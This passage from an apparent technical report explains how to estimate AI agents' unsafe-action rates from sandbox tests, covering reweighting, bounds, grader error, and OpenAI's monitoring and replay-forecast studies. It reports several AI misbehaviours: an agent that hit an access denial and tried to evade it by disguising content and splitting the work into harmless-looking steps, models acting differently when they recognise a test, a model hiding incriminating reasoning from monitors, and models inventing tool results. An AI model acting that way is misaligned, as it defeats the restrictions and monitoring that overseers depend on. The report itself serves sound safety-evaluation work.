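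The reports give no rates, because nobody knows how many sessions went well. Suppose an issue tracker has 100 reports about fixing bugs and 20 about moving databases. If users ran a million bug-fixing sessions and 10,000 database moves, the second task produced reports 20 times as often, despite having a fifth as many. Even with session counts, a developer would know only

reports = sessions × unsafe rate × chance that someone reports it

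and the last two factors are both unknown. A deleted project is hard to overlook, while an oversized database may go unnoticed for months. Al Hasan and Biswas state that their data cannot give failure probabilities for each task and lean towards severe, visible failures.

Bug fixing and setup account for over 65% of the 547 reported incidents, while fixing code and operating software accounted for 43% of sessions in Anthropic's study of Claude Code. Dividing the first share by the second gives about 1.5, but this ratio is not a reliable estimate of how dangerous these tasks are compared with the average. The two datasets use different categories and cover different tools, and users are probably most likely to complain about failures that damage a working system.

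A single confirmed report of unsafe behavior in a situation is enough to add that situation to the list of missing cells, because it shows that the situation occurs in deployment and that its unsafe rate is above zero.

### Reporting the covered share

The simplest way to report a rate honestly is to state how much use it covers, as in "0.5% of sessions, for the 90% of use that the sandbox covers". This requires no assumption about the other 10%, but it doesn't give a rate for all use. Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, give the example of a clinic that wants to know whether offering home test kits for sexually transmitted infections would increase testing. The available trial data include only men, while 57% of the clinic's patients are women. An estimate for men is valid, but the clinic still has to decide what to offer women, and applying the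 estimate to everyone assumes that the kits would affect women's testing as they affect men's.

A developer who releases an agent to all users is in the same position. *DOLCE* (2025) notes that dropping the missing situations from the target population defeats the purpose when those situations are the ones of interest, as they often are in safety work. The developer can, however, limit the deployment to situations the sandbox covers, so that a claim about only those situations is enough. For example, if the sandbox has no runs with persistent memory, the developer can launch the agent with that feature turned off.

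### Worst-case bounds

To say something about all of deployment without guessing, the developer can let the missing rate take every possible value. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the total into a part that the data determine and a part that they do not, and then bound the second part. With C as the covered share and r as the reweighted rate within it,

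C × r ≤ overall rate ≤ C × r + (1 − C)

If C is 90% and r is 0.5%, the overall rate lies between 0.45% and 10.45%. It is 0.45% if every uncovered session is safe and 10.45% if every one is unsafe. These bounds are still valid only if covariate shift holds in the covered part, and they don't account for chance variation.

The width of the range is always 1 − C, here ten points. Repeating the situations already in the sandbox would not narrow it. Narrowing it to one point would require tests that cover 99% of use. When failures are this rare, even a small uncovered share of use can affect the overall failure rate more than everything the sandbox measured.

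An agent is unlikely to act unsafely in every uncovered session, so it is often more useful to calculate how high the unsafe rate in those sessions would have to be to break a release limit. Suppose the developer will release the agent only if the overall rate is below 1%. The covered 90% of sessions contribute 0.45 percentage points, which leaves 0.55 for the remaining 10%. The rate there would have to reach 5.5%, or 11 times the covered rate, to break the limit. Whether that is plausible is a matter of judgement, which people who know the missing situations can discuss. Huang proposes a similar measure for experiments, the smallest difference in an omitted group that would overturn the result.

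Huang also suggests comparing the unknown gap with known ones, by leaving out a group that the data do contain and rescaling the rest. In the four-task example, leaving out data analysis would raise the estimate from 4.3% to 4.4%, and leaving out configuring software would lower it to 3.25%. These changes suggest how much an ordinary missing task might matter, but they are a poor guide to a situation unlike any in the sandbox, such as access to a company's bank account.

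### Filling the gap with a model

A regression model will produce a prediction for an empty cell even without a good basis for one. In the table of session length and access, the unsafe rates were 0.1% for short read-only sessions, 0.5% with either write access or a long session, and 8% with both. If the sandbox had no runs with both, a logistic regression without an interaction term would multiply the two effects and predict about 2.5%, and no one could detect the error from the other three cells. With 6% of deployment in the missing cell, the overall estimate would be 0.40% instead of 0.73%.

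The same thing happens when a numerical variable goes beyond the range covered by the data. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) illustrates this with several curves that agree where there are data and diverge widely where there are none.

Khan and colleagues replace the single prediction with a limit on how fast the unsafe rate can change. Suppose the longest sandbox tasks take an hour and have an unsafe rate of 2%, while the uncovered 10% of sessions have three-hour tasks. If the rate changes by at most two percentage points per extra hour, the uncovered sessions have a rate between 0% and 6%. The range for the overall rate then shrinks from 0.45–10.45% to 0.45–1.05%, or to 0.45–1.45% if the limit is four points per hour. Reporting both ranges shows how much the result depends on the assumed limit.

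Sandbox data can show that such a limit is too small, but not that it is large enough beyond the last observation. Agents' behaviour may also change abruptly, as in the *Governance Decay* experiments, where violations began only after the software had summarised the history. A limit based on shorter sessions would not have allowed for that jump.

Outside knowledge can also make up for missing situations. Zivich and colleagues' model includes an estimate of how the missing group differs, drawn repeatedly from a range of plausible values so that the final result reflects the uncertainty. They point out that ignoring the missing group makes the stronger assumption that the difference is exactly zero. They tested the method by removing the women from a trial. It recovered the right answer when the outside information was good, but that information came from the women they had removed. A developer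 would have to rely on results from another agent or on expert opinion, and should name the source beside the estimate.

### Choosing the next tests

New runs are most valuable for missing situations that are both common and poorly understood. The developer can rank these situations by multiplying each one's share of deployment by the width of its plausible range of rates. The table divides the uncovered 10% into three hypothetical parts.

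| Missing situation | Share of sessions | Plausible unsafe rate | Possible contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of several hours | 4% | 0–10% | 0–0.40 |
| Notes from earlier sessions | 5% | 0–3% | 0–0.15 |
| Live payment credentials | 1% | 0–60% | 0–0.60 |

The situations the sandbox covers contribute 0.45 points, so the overall rate lies between 0.45% and 1.60%. Payment credentials should be tested first because they could add up to 0.60 points, even though they are the rarest of the three missing situations. If 60 independent test runs with payment credentials produced no unsafe action, the 95% upper limit on their rate would fall from 60% to about 5%, and the most they could add would fall to 0.05 points. This would lower the top of the overall range to 1.05%. The next runs should then go to the tasks that last several hours.

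The ranking depends on the plausible ranges, which are guesses. A developer who knew nothing about the rates would have to use 0–100% for all three, which would put the most common situation first. If some failures are much worse than others, each product can also include a factor for severity, since an unauthorised payment may do more damage than a misplaced file.

Live payment credentials cannot go into an isolated sandbox. The developer can build an imitation payment service so that the cell has runs, but the result then depends on the agent treating the imitation like the real thing. The developer can also run a small release with real accounts and customers, in which a person must approve every payment, and record what the agent tried to do before any money moves.

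## When the same situation produces a different rate

An imitation payment service can supply runs for an empty cell, but an agent may treat it differently from a real one. The sandbox rate aₖ then differs from the deployment rate bₖ even though every recorded feature is the same, so the covariate shift assumption fails and reweighting cannot correct the result. The difference can come from the environment or from the agent recognising that it is in a test. It can also come from the grader, the person or program that decides whether a run was unsafe, even if the agent behaves identically in both places.

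### Tools, instructions and human approval

Sandboxes often replace outside services with a simple program or a language model, whose responses may be tidier than real ones. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. Suppose an agent is unsafe in 1% of sessions when its tools work and in 10% when one of them fails. If tools fail in 2% of sandbox sessions and 20% of real ones, the agent will be unsafe in about 1.2% of sandbox sessions and 2.8% of real ones, even though the tasks are the same.

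The agent's standing instructions also affect the rate. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an agent at OpenAI that met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into small steps that each looked harmless, before switching to an approach that respected the restriction. OpenAI concluded that the wording of the agent's instructions had encouraged this and reworded them, which made similar incidents rarer but did not end them. A sandbox that still used the old wording would give the wrong rate for the deployed agent, even on the same tasks.

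In deployment, a person may also have to approve risky actions. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of production agents run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. *ClashBench* (2026), which tests whether agents take computing resources from others by destructive means, runs on single machines without a production system's approval process. Partly for this reason, it presents its results as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such incidents happen.

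When reviewers must approve an agent's actions, evaluators need to specify whether the rate counts attempts or completed actions. If an agent attempts something unsafe in 5% of sessions and reviewers stop four-fifths of the attempts, 1% of sessions contain a completed unsafe action. A developer who compared the sandbox's 5% with the 1% in the logs might wrongly conclude that the agent was five times safer with real users. Automatic safeguards also lower the rate of completed unsafe actions. OpenAI's estimates for GPT-5.5 cover the model alone, and the company expects lower rates in production, where other safeguards operate.

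### A world that moves while the agent thinks

*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a single difference in the environment can matter. Eight models that take both text and images steered through simulated city streets with pedestrians, vehicles, traffic rules and hazards such as spilled oil. In the paused mode, the street froze while the model chose its next move, and in the real-time mode everything kept moving. Each model attempted the same 36 crowded routes in both modes, for a total of 288 trips per mode.

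| Result | Paused | Real time |
|---|---|---|
| Trips that reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Trips that reached it without a safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per trip | 3.31 | 40.68 |
| Collisions per trip while the model was choosing | 0 | 34.31 |
| Collisions per trip while it was moving | 3.31 | 6.38 |

The number of safe, completed trips fell from 57 to 2. Since the routes were the same, weighting the paused trips by route would give every trip a weight of 1 and leave the paused result unchanged.

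The collision counts probably overstate the difference, because prolonged contact with one pedestrian can count as several collisions. Repeated counting does not affect the share of safe trips. The instructions also differed between modes. In the real-time version, models were told that the street would keep moving and were encouraged to make short moves, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the clock.

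The change of mode also changed which model looked safest. Inkling had the fewest collisions when the street paused, at 1.22 per trip, but had 36.64 in real time. Claude Fable 5.1 had the fewest in real time, at 18.94, while Grok 4.6 rose from 2.69 when the street paused to 78.36 in real time. A developer relying on a paused test could therefore choose the wrong model and underestimate its collision rate.

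Xu and colleagues also ran a calculation very close to reweighting. Models chose the longest moves, of four metres, in 15.2% of real-time choices, compared with 32.7% in the other mode. This might have happened only because real-time trips contained more close pedestrians and recent collisions. To check, they sorted choices into cells by how close the nearest obstacle had been and whether a collision had just occurred, then gave both modes the same mix of cells. The share of long moves still fell for six of the eight models. Averaged over all eight, matching the mix roughly halved the fall, from 17.5 percentage points to about 8.6. The remaining fall was a change in behaviour within the cells, but the cells were coarse, and finer ones might have reduced it further.

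Even the speed of the model's servers can change the result. When Xu and colleagues raised reasoning effort above the default, collisions during movement fell from 6.4 to 5.9 per trip, but collisions while the models were choosing what to do rose from 34.3 to 56.1. Fable's average response time rose from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds, and its collisions more than tripled.

Most software agents do not have to avoid pedestrians, so we can infer little about them from the size of these effects. But a coding agent can also act on old information. It may read a file, work for ten minutes and then overwrite a change that a colleague made in the meantime. This cannot happen in a sandbox where nobody else edits the files.

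### Recognising the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues used three measures to compare GPT-5.2's behaviour in conventional tests, real conversations and replayed conversations, in which the model writes a new reply to a real user's message.

For the first, OpenAI showed complete records to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each record came from a test. The copies labelled nearly all conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). This measures whether a model can tell the difference when asked, but the model may never consider the question during the task.

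The other two measures were based on the model's written reasoning. In alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the type of test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about oversight more broadly in 62% to 76% of the alignment runs and 0.12% of real conversations. For all three measures, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real ones.

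These figures do not show how much recognition changes the rate of unsafe actions. Suppose an agent recognises 99% of sandbox runs and 5% of real sessions as tests, and is unsafe in 1% of the sessions it recognises and 4% of the others. Then

sandbox rate = 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 4% = 1.03%

deployment rate = 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 4% = 3.85%

The developer could try weighting runs by whether the agent recognised the test, but each run in which it didn't would need a weight of 95. A sandbox of 1,000 runs would contain only about ten such runs, and on average 0.4 of them would be unsafe. Making the tests look more like real use is a better remedy.

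### Errors made by the grader

A grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of unsafe runs that it flags. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of safe runs that it flags by mistake. Together they give

flagged rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

The next table uses a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| True unsafe-action rate | Flagged rate | Share of flagged runs that are really unsafe |
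|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |
| 1% | 1.89% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 8% |

At a true failure rate of 10%, typical of a test built to provoke failures, the grader's two kinds of error almost cancel. At 0.1%, which is more like ordinary use, the grader's estimate is eleven times the true rate. A grader that estimates the rate accurately in the sandbox may therefore not do so in deployment.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives the correction used earlier for mislabelled cells:

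true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

With the unrounded flagged rate of 1.089%, this gives (1.089 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 0.1%, the correct rate. If the grader's error rates are the same in every cell, the developer can apply the correction once, after weighting. The 4.3% in the four-task example would then become (4.3 − 1) / 0.89 ≈ 3.7%. If the error rates differ between cells, the developer needs to correct each cell's rate before weighting.

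For rare failures, the correction requires knowing f more accurately than is practical. If the developer runs the grader on 2,000 sessions known to be safe and it flags 20, the 95% interval for f is roughly 0.6% to 1.5%, so the corrected rate could be anything from zero to about 0.5%.

It is usually better to have people check the flagged sessions. Among 100,000 sessions with a true rate of 0.1%, the grader would flag 90 unsafe sessions and 999 safe ones. Reviewers who read all 1,089 would remove the false alarms. The developer could then divide the remaining 90 by the sensitivity to get the correct number of unsafe sessions, 100, without needing f.

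The sensitivity is harder to measure, because the ten unsafe sessions that the grader missed are scattered among almost 99,000 others. Developers therefore test graders on known examples. OpenAI tested its monitor for coding agents on 21 real internal transcripts that it had rated 3 on a severity scale from 0 to 4. It ran the monitor ten times on each transcript, and 97.6% of the runs gave a rating of at least 3. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%. Even a monitor that caught all 21 examples might miss up to about 13% of similar cases, and known examples are probably easier to detect than unnoticed ones.

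The monitor also did worse when OpenAI removed the relevant kind of misbehaviour from its instructions and ran it again on severe cases from real traffic. It rated 95% of them at least 2, but fewer than half at least 3, the level at which people mainly review transcripts.

A grader's sensitivity can also change with the agent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, so a grader that relies on that reasoning might flag fewer of Astra's unsafe actions even if Astra committed just as many. Graders can also misjudge a whole kind of request. OpenAI traced GPT-5.5's low score on hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow.

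The sandbox and deployment often have different graders. In a sandbox, a program can inspect the files after each run, while a deployment monitor may have only the transcript. Suppose the true rate is 1% in both places. A sandbox grader with 95% sensitivity and no false alarms would report 0.95%, and a deployment monitor with 70% sensitivity and a 1% false alarm rate would report 1.69%. The agent would appear almost 80% more dangerous after release even though its behavior had not changed. To avoid this, the developer can run the deployment monitor on the sandbox transcripts too.

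### Forecasts from replayed conversations

The study by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI is the most detailed published comparison of safety forecasts with later results. It forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by replaying an earlier model's conversations, rather than by reweighting tests. The same graders check the replays before release and real conversations afterwards.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. It tracks 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which eleven involve content that OpenAI's policies prohibit, such as harassment, and nine involve dishonesty and similar faults, such as inventing a tool's results. The sample leaves out business customers, API use, conversations with attached files and the coding agent Codex, so these forecasts are mostly about chat.

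The replays were good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's sets of challenging prompts, which are real messages that earlier models handled badly. The comparison covered nine kinds of prohibited content and three model releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

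Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts were about extremism. None of the models gave an unsafe reply to those prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, which the study counts as wrong. Without extremism, the replays got 9 out of 10 predictions right and the challenging prompts got 7 out of 10. The replays still did better, but by less than the headline percentages suggest, and on very few cases.

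Predicting the rate itself was harder. According to OpenAI, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times larger. The company also says the method cannot measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
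|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what it has reason to think is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The last row shows the 21-fold error mentioned at the start. The replays predicted that this behaviour, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, would become much rarer, but it became three times as common. Assuming the same rate for GPT-5.4 as for GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about 3.

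Overall, the replay forecasts did not clearly outperform that simple assumption. They were better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was no better, and the statistical test did not support the claim that they were more accurate (p = 0.66). They were better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This pattern is of limited use to developers because they do not know before release which rates will change.

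Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the replay system and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After seeing the results, they found two mistakes in the comparison figures, and correcting each one made the replays look worse. One of the mistakes was a rate for GPT-5.2 that should have been 267.7 instead of 74.

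The final corrected tests were therefore not outcome-blind. In the test against challenging prompts, the p-value was 0.135 with the March forecasts, 0.006 with the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. Williams and colleagues say the 0.047 result should not count as confirmation, even though it is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Where the forecast errors came from

To find the source of the errors, they also replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment with GPT-5.4. This replay uses the same model and conversations as the real replies, so any difference between them comes from the replay environment. The original forecast used GPT-5.2's conversations, so comparing it with this replay shows the effect of the change in conversations. These two comparisons correspond to the two sums in the first section of this report: the environment affects the rates bₖ − aₖ, and the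 conversations affect the shares qₖ − pₖ.

The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Errors from the environment and from the mix of conversations sometimes partly cancelled, so correcting only the mix would have made some forecasts worse.

A reweighted sandbox rate has the same weakness. A hand-built sandbox is likely to be less realistic than a replay of real conversations, so its environment could cause errors at least as large as the replay's, and reweighting would not remove them.

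But the study does not test reweighting, because it never applies weights to the results of a hand-built test and checks the estimate. In a hand-built test, the error from the mix of situations can be far larger than a factor of 2.5, as the 300-fold gap between OpenAI's two harassment figures for GPT-5.5 suggests. Reweighting could therefore remove most of the error in a sandbox rate and still leave an estimate several times too high or too low.

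Part of the environment error may also be fixable. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of it came from generating the replayed replies with different software from that used for real users. They have since changed this. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the median error from the replay environment is a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content.

According to the same card, OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the replay system had changed too much. In April it had estimated that about 56 in 100,000 turns with GPT-5.5 would break its harassment rules. In July it estimated 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but when it replayed both models with the new system, it found no significant difference in harassment between them. Most of the drop is therefore probably due to changes in measurement or traffic.

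Comparing two replays in this way cancels some of the errors they share. A developer who has both sandbox and deployment results for an old agent can use the same idea to adjust a forecast for a new one:

new forecast = old deployment rate × (new reweighted rate / old reweighted rate)

This adjustment assumes the sandbox is wrong by the same factor for both agents. Williams and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.4 allow a rough check, using replayed rates in place of reweighted ones. For harassment, the adjustment raises the forecast from 36.5 to about 54 per 100,000, much closer to the observed 63.4. For sexual content, it lowers the forecast from 92.1 to about 81, further from the observed 110.2. The adjustment is worth calculating but does not reliably improve the forecast.

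Replaying 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection gave an average forecast error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI conversations. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is useful but fairly weak evidence for people without access to private logs, and it covers only chat.

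The WildChat conversations come from an older mix of users and requests, but the replay environment and graders are the same. Someone with access to OpenAI's logs could therefore test weighting directly by weighting these conversations to match recent use and measuring how much of the gap between 2.44 and 1.75 disappears.

### Replaying the work of agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because each action may depend on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems could cause the very harm that the developer wants to predict. For internal Codex sessions, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator four kinds of help:

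- the original session, so that the same tool call could receive the same response, including any failure
- a copy of the project's files as they were at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services.

They tested the simulator by showing another model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asking which was real. The model picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected if the model couldn't tell them apart.

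This test shows that the simulation looks realistic to a language model, but an agent could still behave differently in it. Comparing simulated and real rates of misbehaviour is a better check. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's own coding sessions with GPT-5.4, the rates were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. That is encouraging, but it is the easiest case, since the same model is likely to repeat many of the original tool calls. The original session helps less when a new model takes a different path.

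OpenAI has since used these replays to compare new agents with old ones. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 both had a severity-3 rate of 0.01%, and neither reached severity 4. GPT-5.5 had slightly more low-severity problems, such as treating existing work as its own or making changes when the user had only asked a question. OpenAI calls these results an additional signal about internal use rather than a direct measure of safety for outside customers. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks.

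### Counts from agents in use

No published study appears to have reweighted an agent's sandbox rate by real usage and then checked it against the rate in production. Such a study would need the same definition of an unsafe action in both settings, and graders whose error rates are known. These requirements are difficult to meet, as the available production counts show.

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own employees use. Tarre reports that in five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of agent runs, covering 99.9% of this traffic. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level. If there were 20 million runs, that would be about one moderate alert per 20,000 runs, or 0.005%.

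This figure is not an unsafe-action rate, because it includes many alerts from employees who were deliberately testing the system and omits an unknown number of cases that the monitor missed. Removing the tests would lower the figure, and adding the missed cases would raise it. OpenAI says it cannot yet measure the number of missed cases with confidence. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, but that check covers only incidents someone had noticed.

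The similarity between 0.005% and the 0.01% from the GPT-5.5 replays means little, even though both come from OpenAI's internal coding agents. The replays used a newer monitor and graded only the final turn of each session, and "moderate" may not correspond to severity 3.

The absence of alerts at the highest level is more informative, but it also depends on the monitor's sensitivity. With no alerts in 20 million independent runs, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1.5 in 10 million for a perfect monitor. If the monitor catches only a tenth of such cases, the limit is ten times higher.

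*Wink* (2026), which studies how to correct coding agents when they go wrong, describes a smaller programme that measures more ordinary faults. Its classifiers checked a tenth of daily production traffic, about 8,000 sessions, for several kinds of misbehaviour. Departures from the user's instructions and failed tool calls were the most common kinds in its reference data. The checks were meant to establish a baseline before trying to reduce these faults. A test of reweighting would need a similar baseline for unsafe actions.

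More production counts may become available. OpenAI now monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra, for outside customers as well as its own staff. A developer with this kind of data could publish the raw sandbox rate, the reweighted rate and the later production rate side by side. Reporting the rates week by week would also help, since Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the model's instructions may have caused some of that variation.

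### How large an unrecorded difference would matter

Before release, the developer has no production rate to compare with, but can calculate how wrong the sandbox rates would have to be to change a decision. The simplest way is to multiply every cell's rate by the same factor. In the four-task example, the reweighted rate is 4.3% of sessions. If the developer will release the agent only when the rate is below 6%, the decision changes once the deployment rates are 6 / 4.3 ≈ 1.4 times the sandbox rates. This margin is small compared with the error in the replay forecasts, which were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5.

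The difference may affect only one kind of task. Configuring software contributes 1.44 percentage points of the 4.3%, so its rate would have to rise by a factor of about 2.2, from 12% to 26%, for that change alone to bring the total to the limit. Managing files contributes only 0.66 points, so its rate would have to rise by a factor of about 3.6. If configuring software also has the least realistic simulated tools, the developer should improve those tools first.

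If a cell had no unsafe runs, multiplying its rate by any factor still gives zero, so the developer can add a difference instead. Coding makes up 60% of use in the example, so adding one percentage point to its rate raises the total by 0.6 points, whatever the sandbox rate was.

The factor is easier to judge if it refers to something specific. Suppose an unrecorded feature, such as other people editing the same files, multiplies the risk of an unsafe action by R. If it is present in a share u of sandbox runs and a share v of real sessions in the same cell, then

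deployment rate / sandbox rate = (1 + v(R − 1)) / (1 + u(R − 1))

The next table applies this to all four tasks in the example, with the feature present in 10% of sandbox runs.

| Effect of the feature on risk | Present in 20% of real sessions | Present in 40% | Present in 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles it | 4.7% | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| Triples it | 5.0% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| Multiplies it by five | 5.5% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

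The rate is below 6% in every case where the feature is present in 20% of real sessions, and above 6% in every case where it is present in 80%. A developer who doesn't know how often people edit files while the agent is working could find out from a sample of real sessions, without judging whether any of them were unsafe.

Under the formula, a feature that multiplies risk by R can raise the deployment rate to at most R times the sandbox rate, even if the feature is absent from the sandbox and present in every real session. In this example, a feature that raises risk by less than 40% could not change the release decision by itself. Several such features together could, and their effects may multiply.
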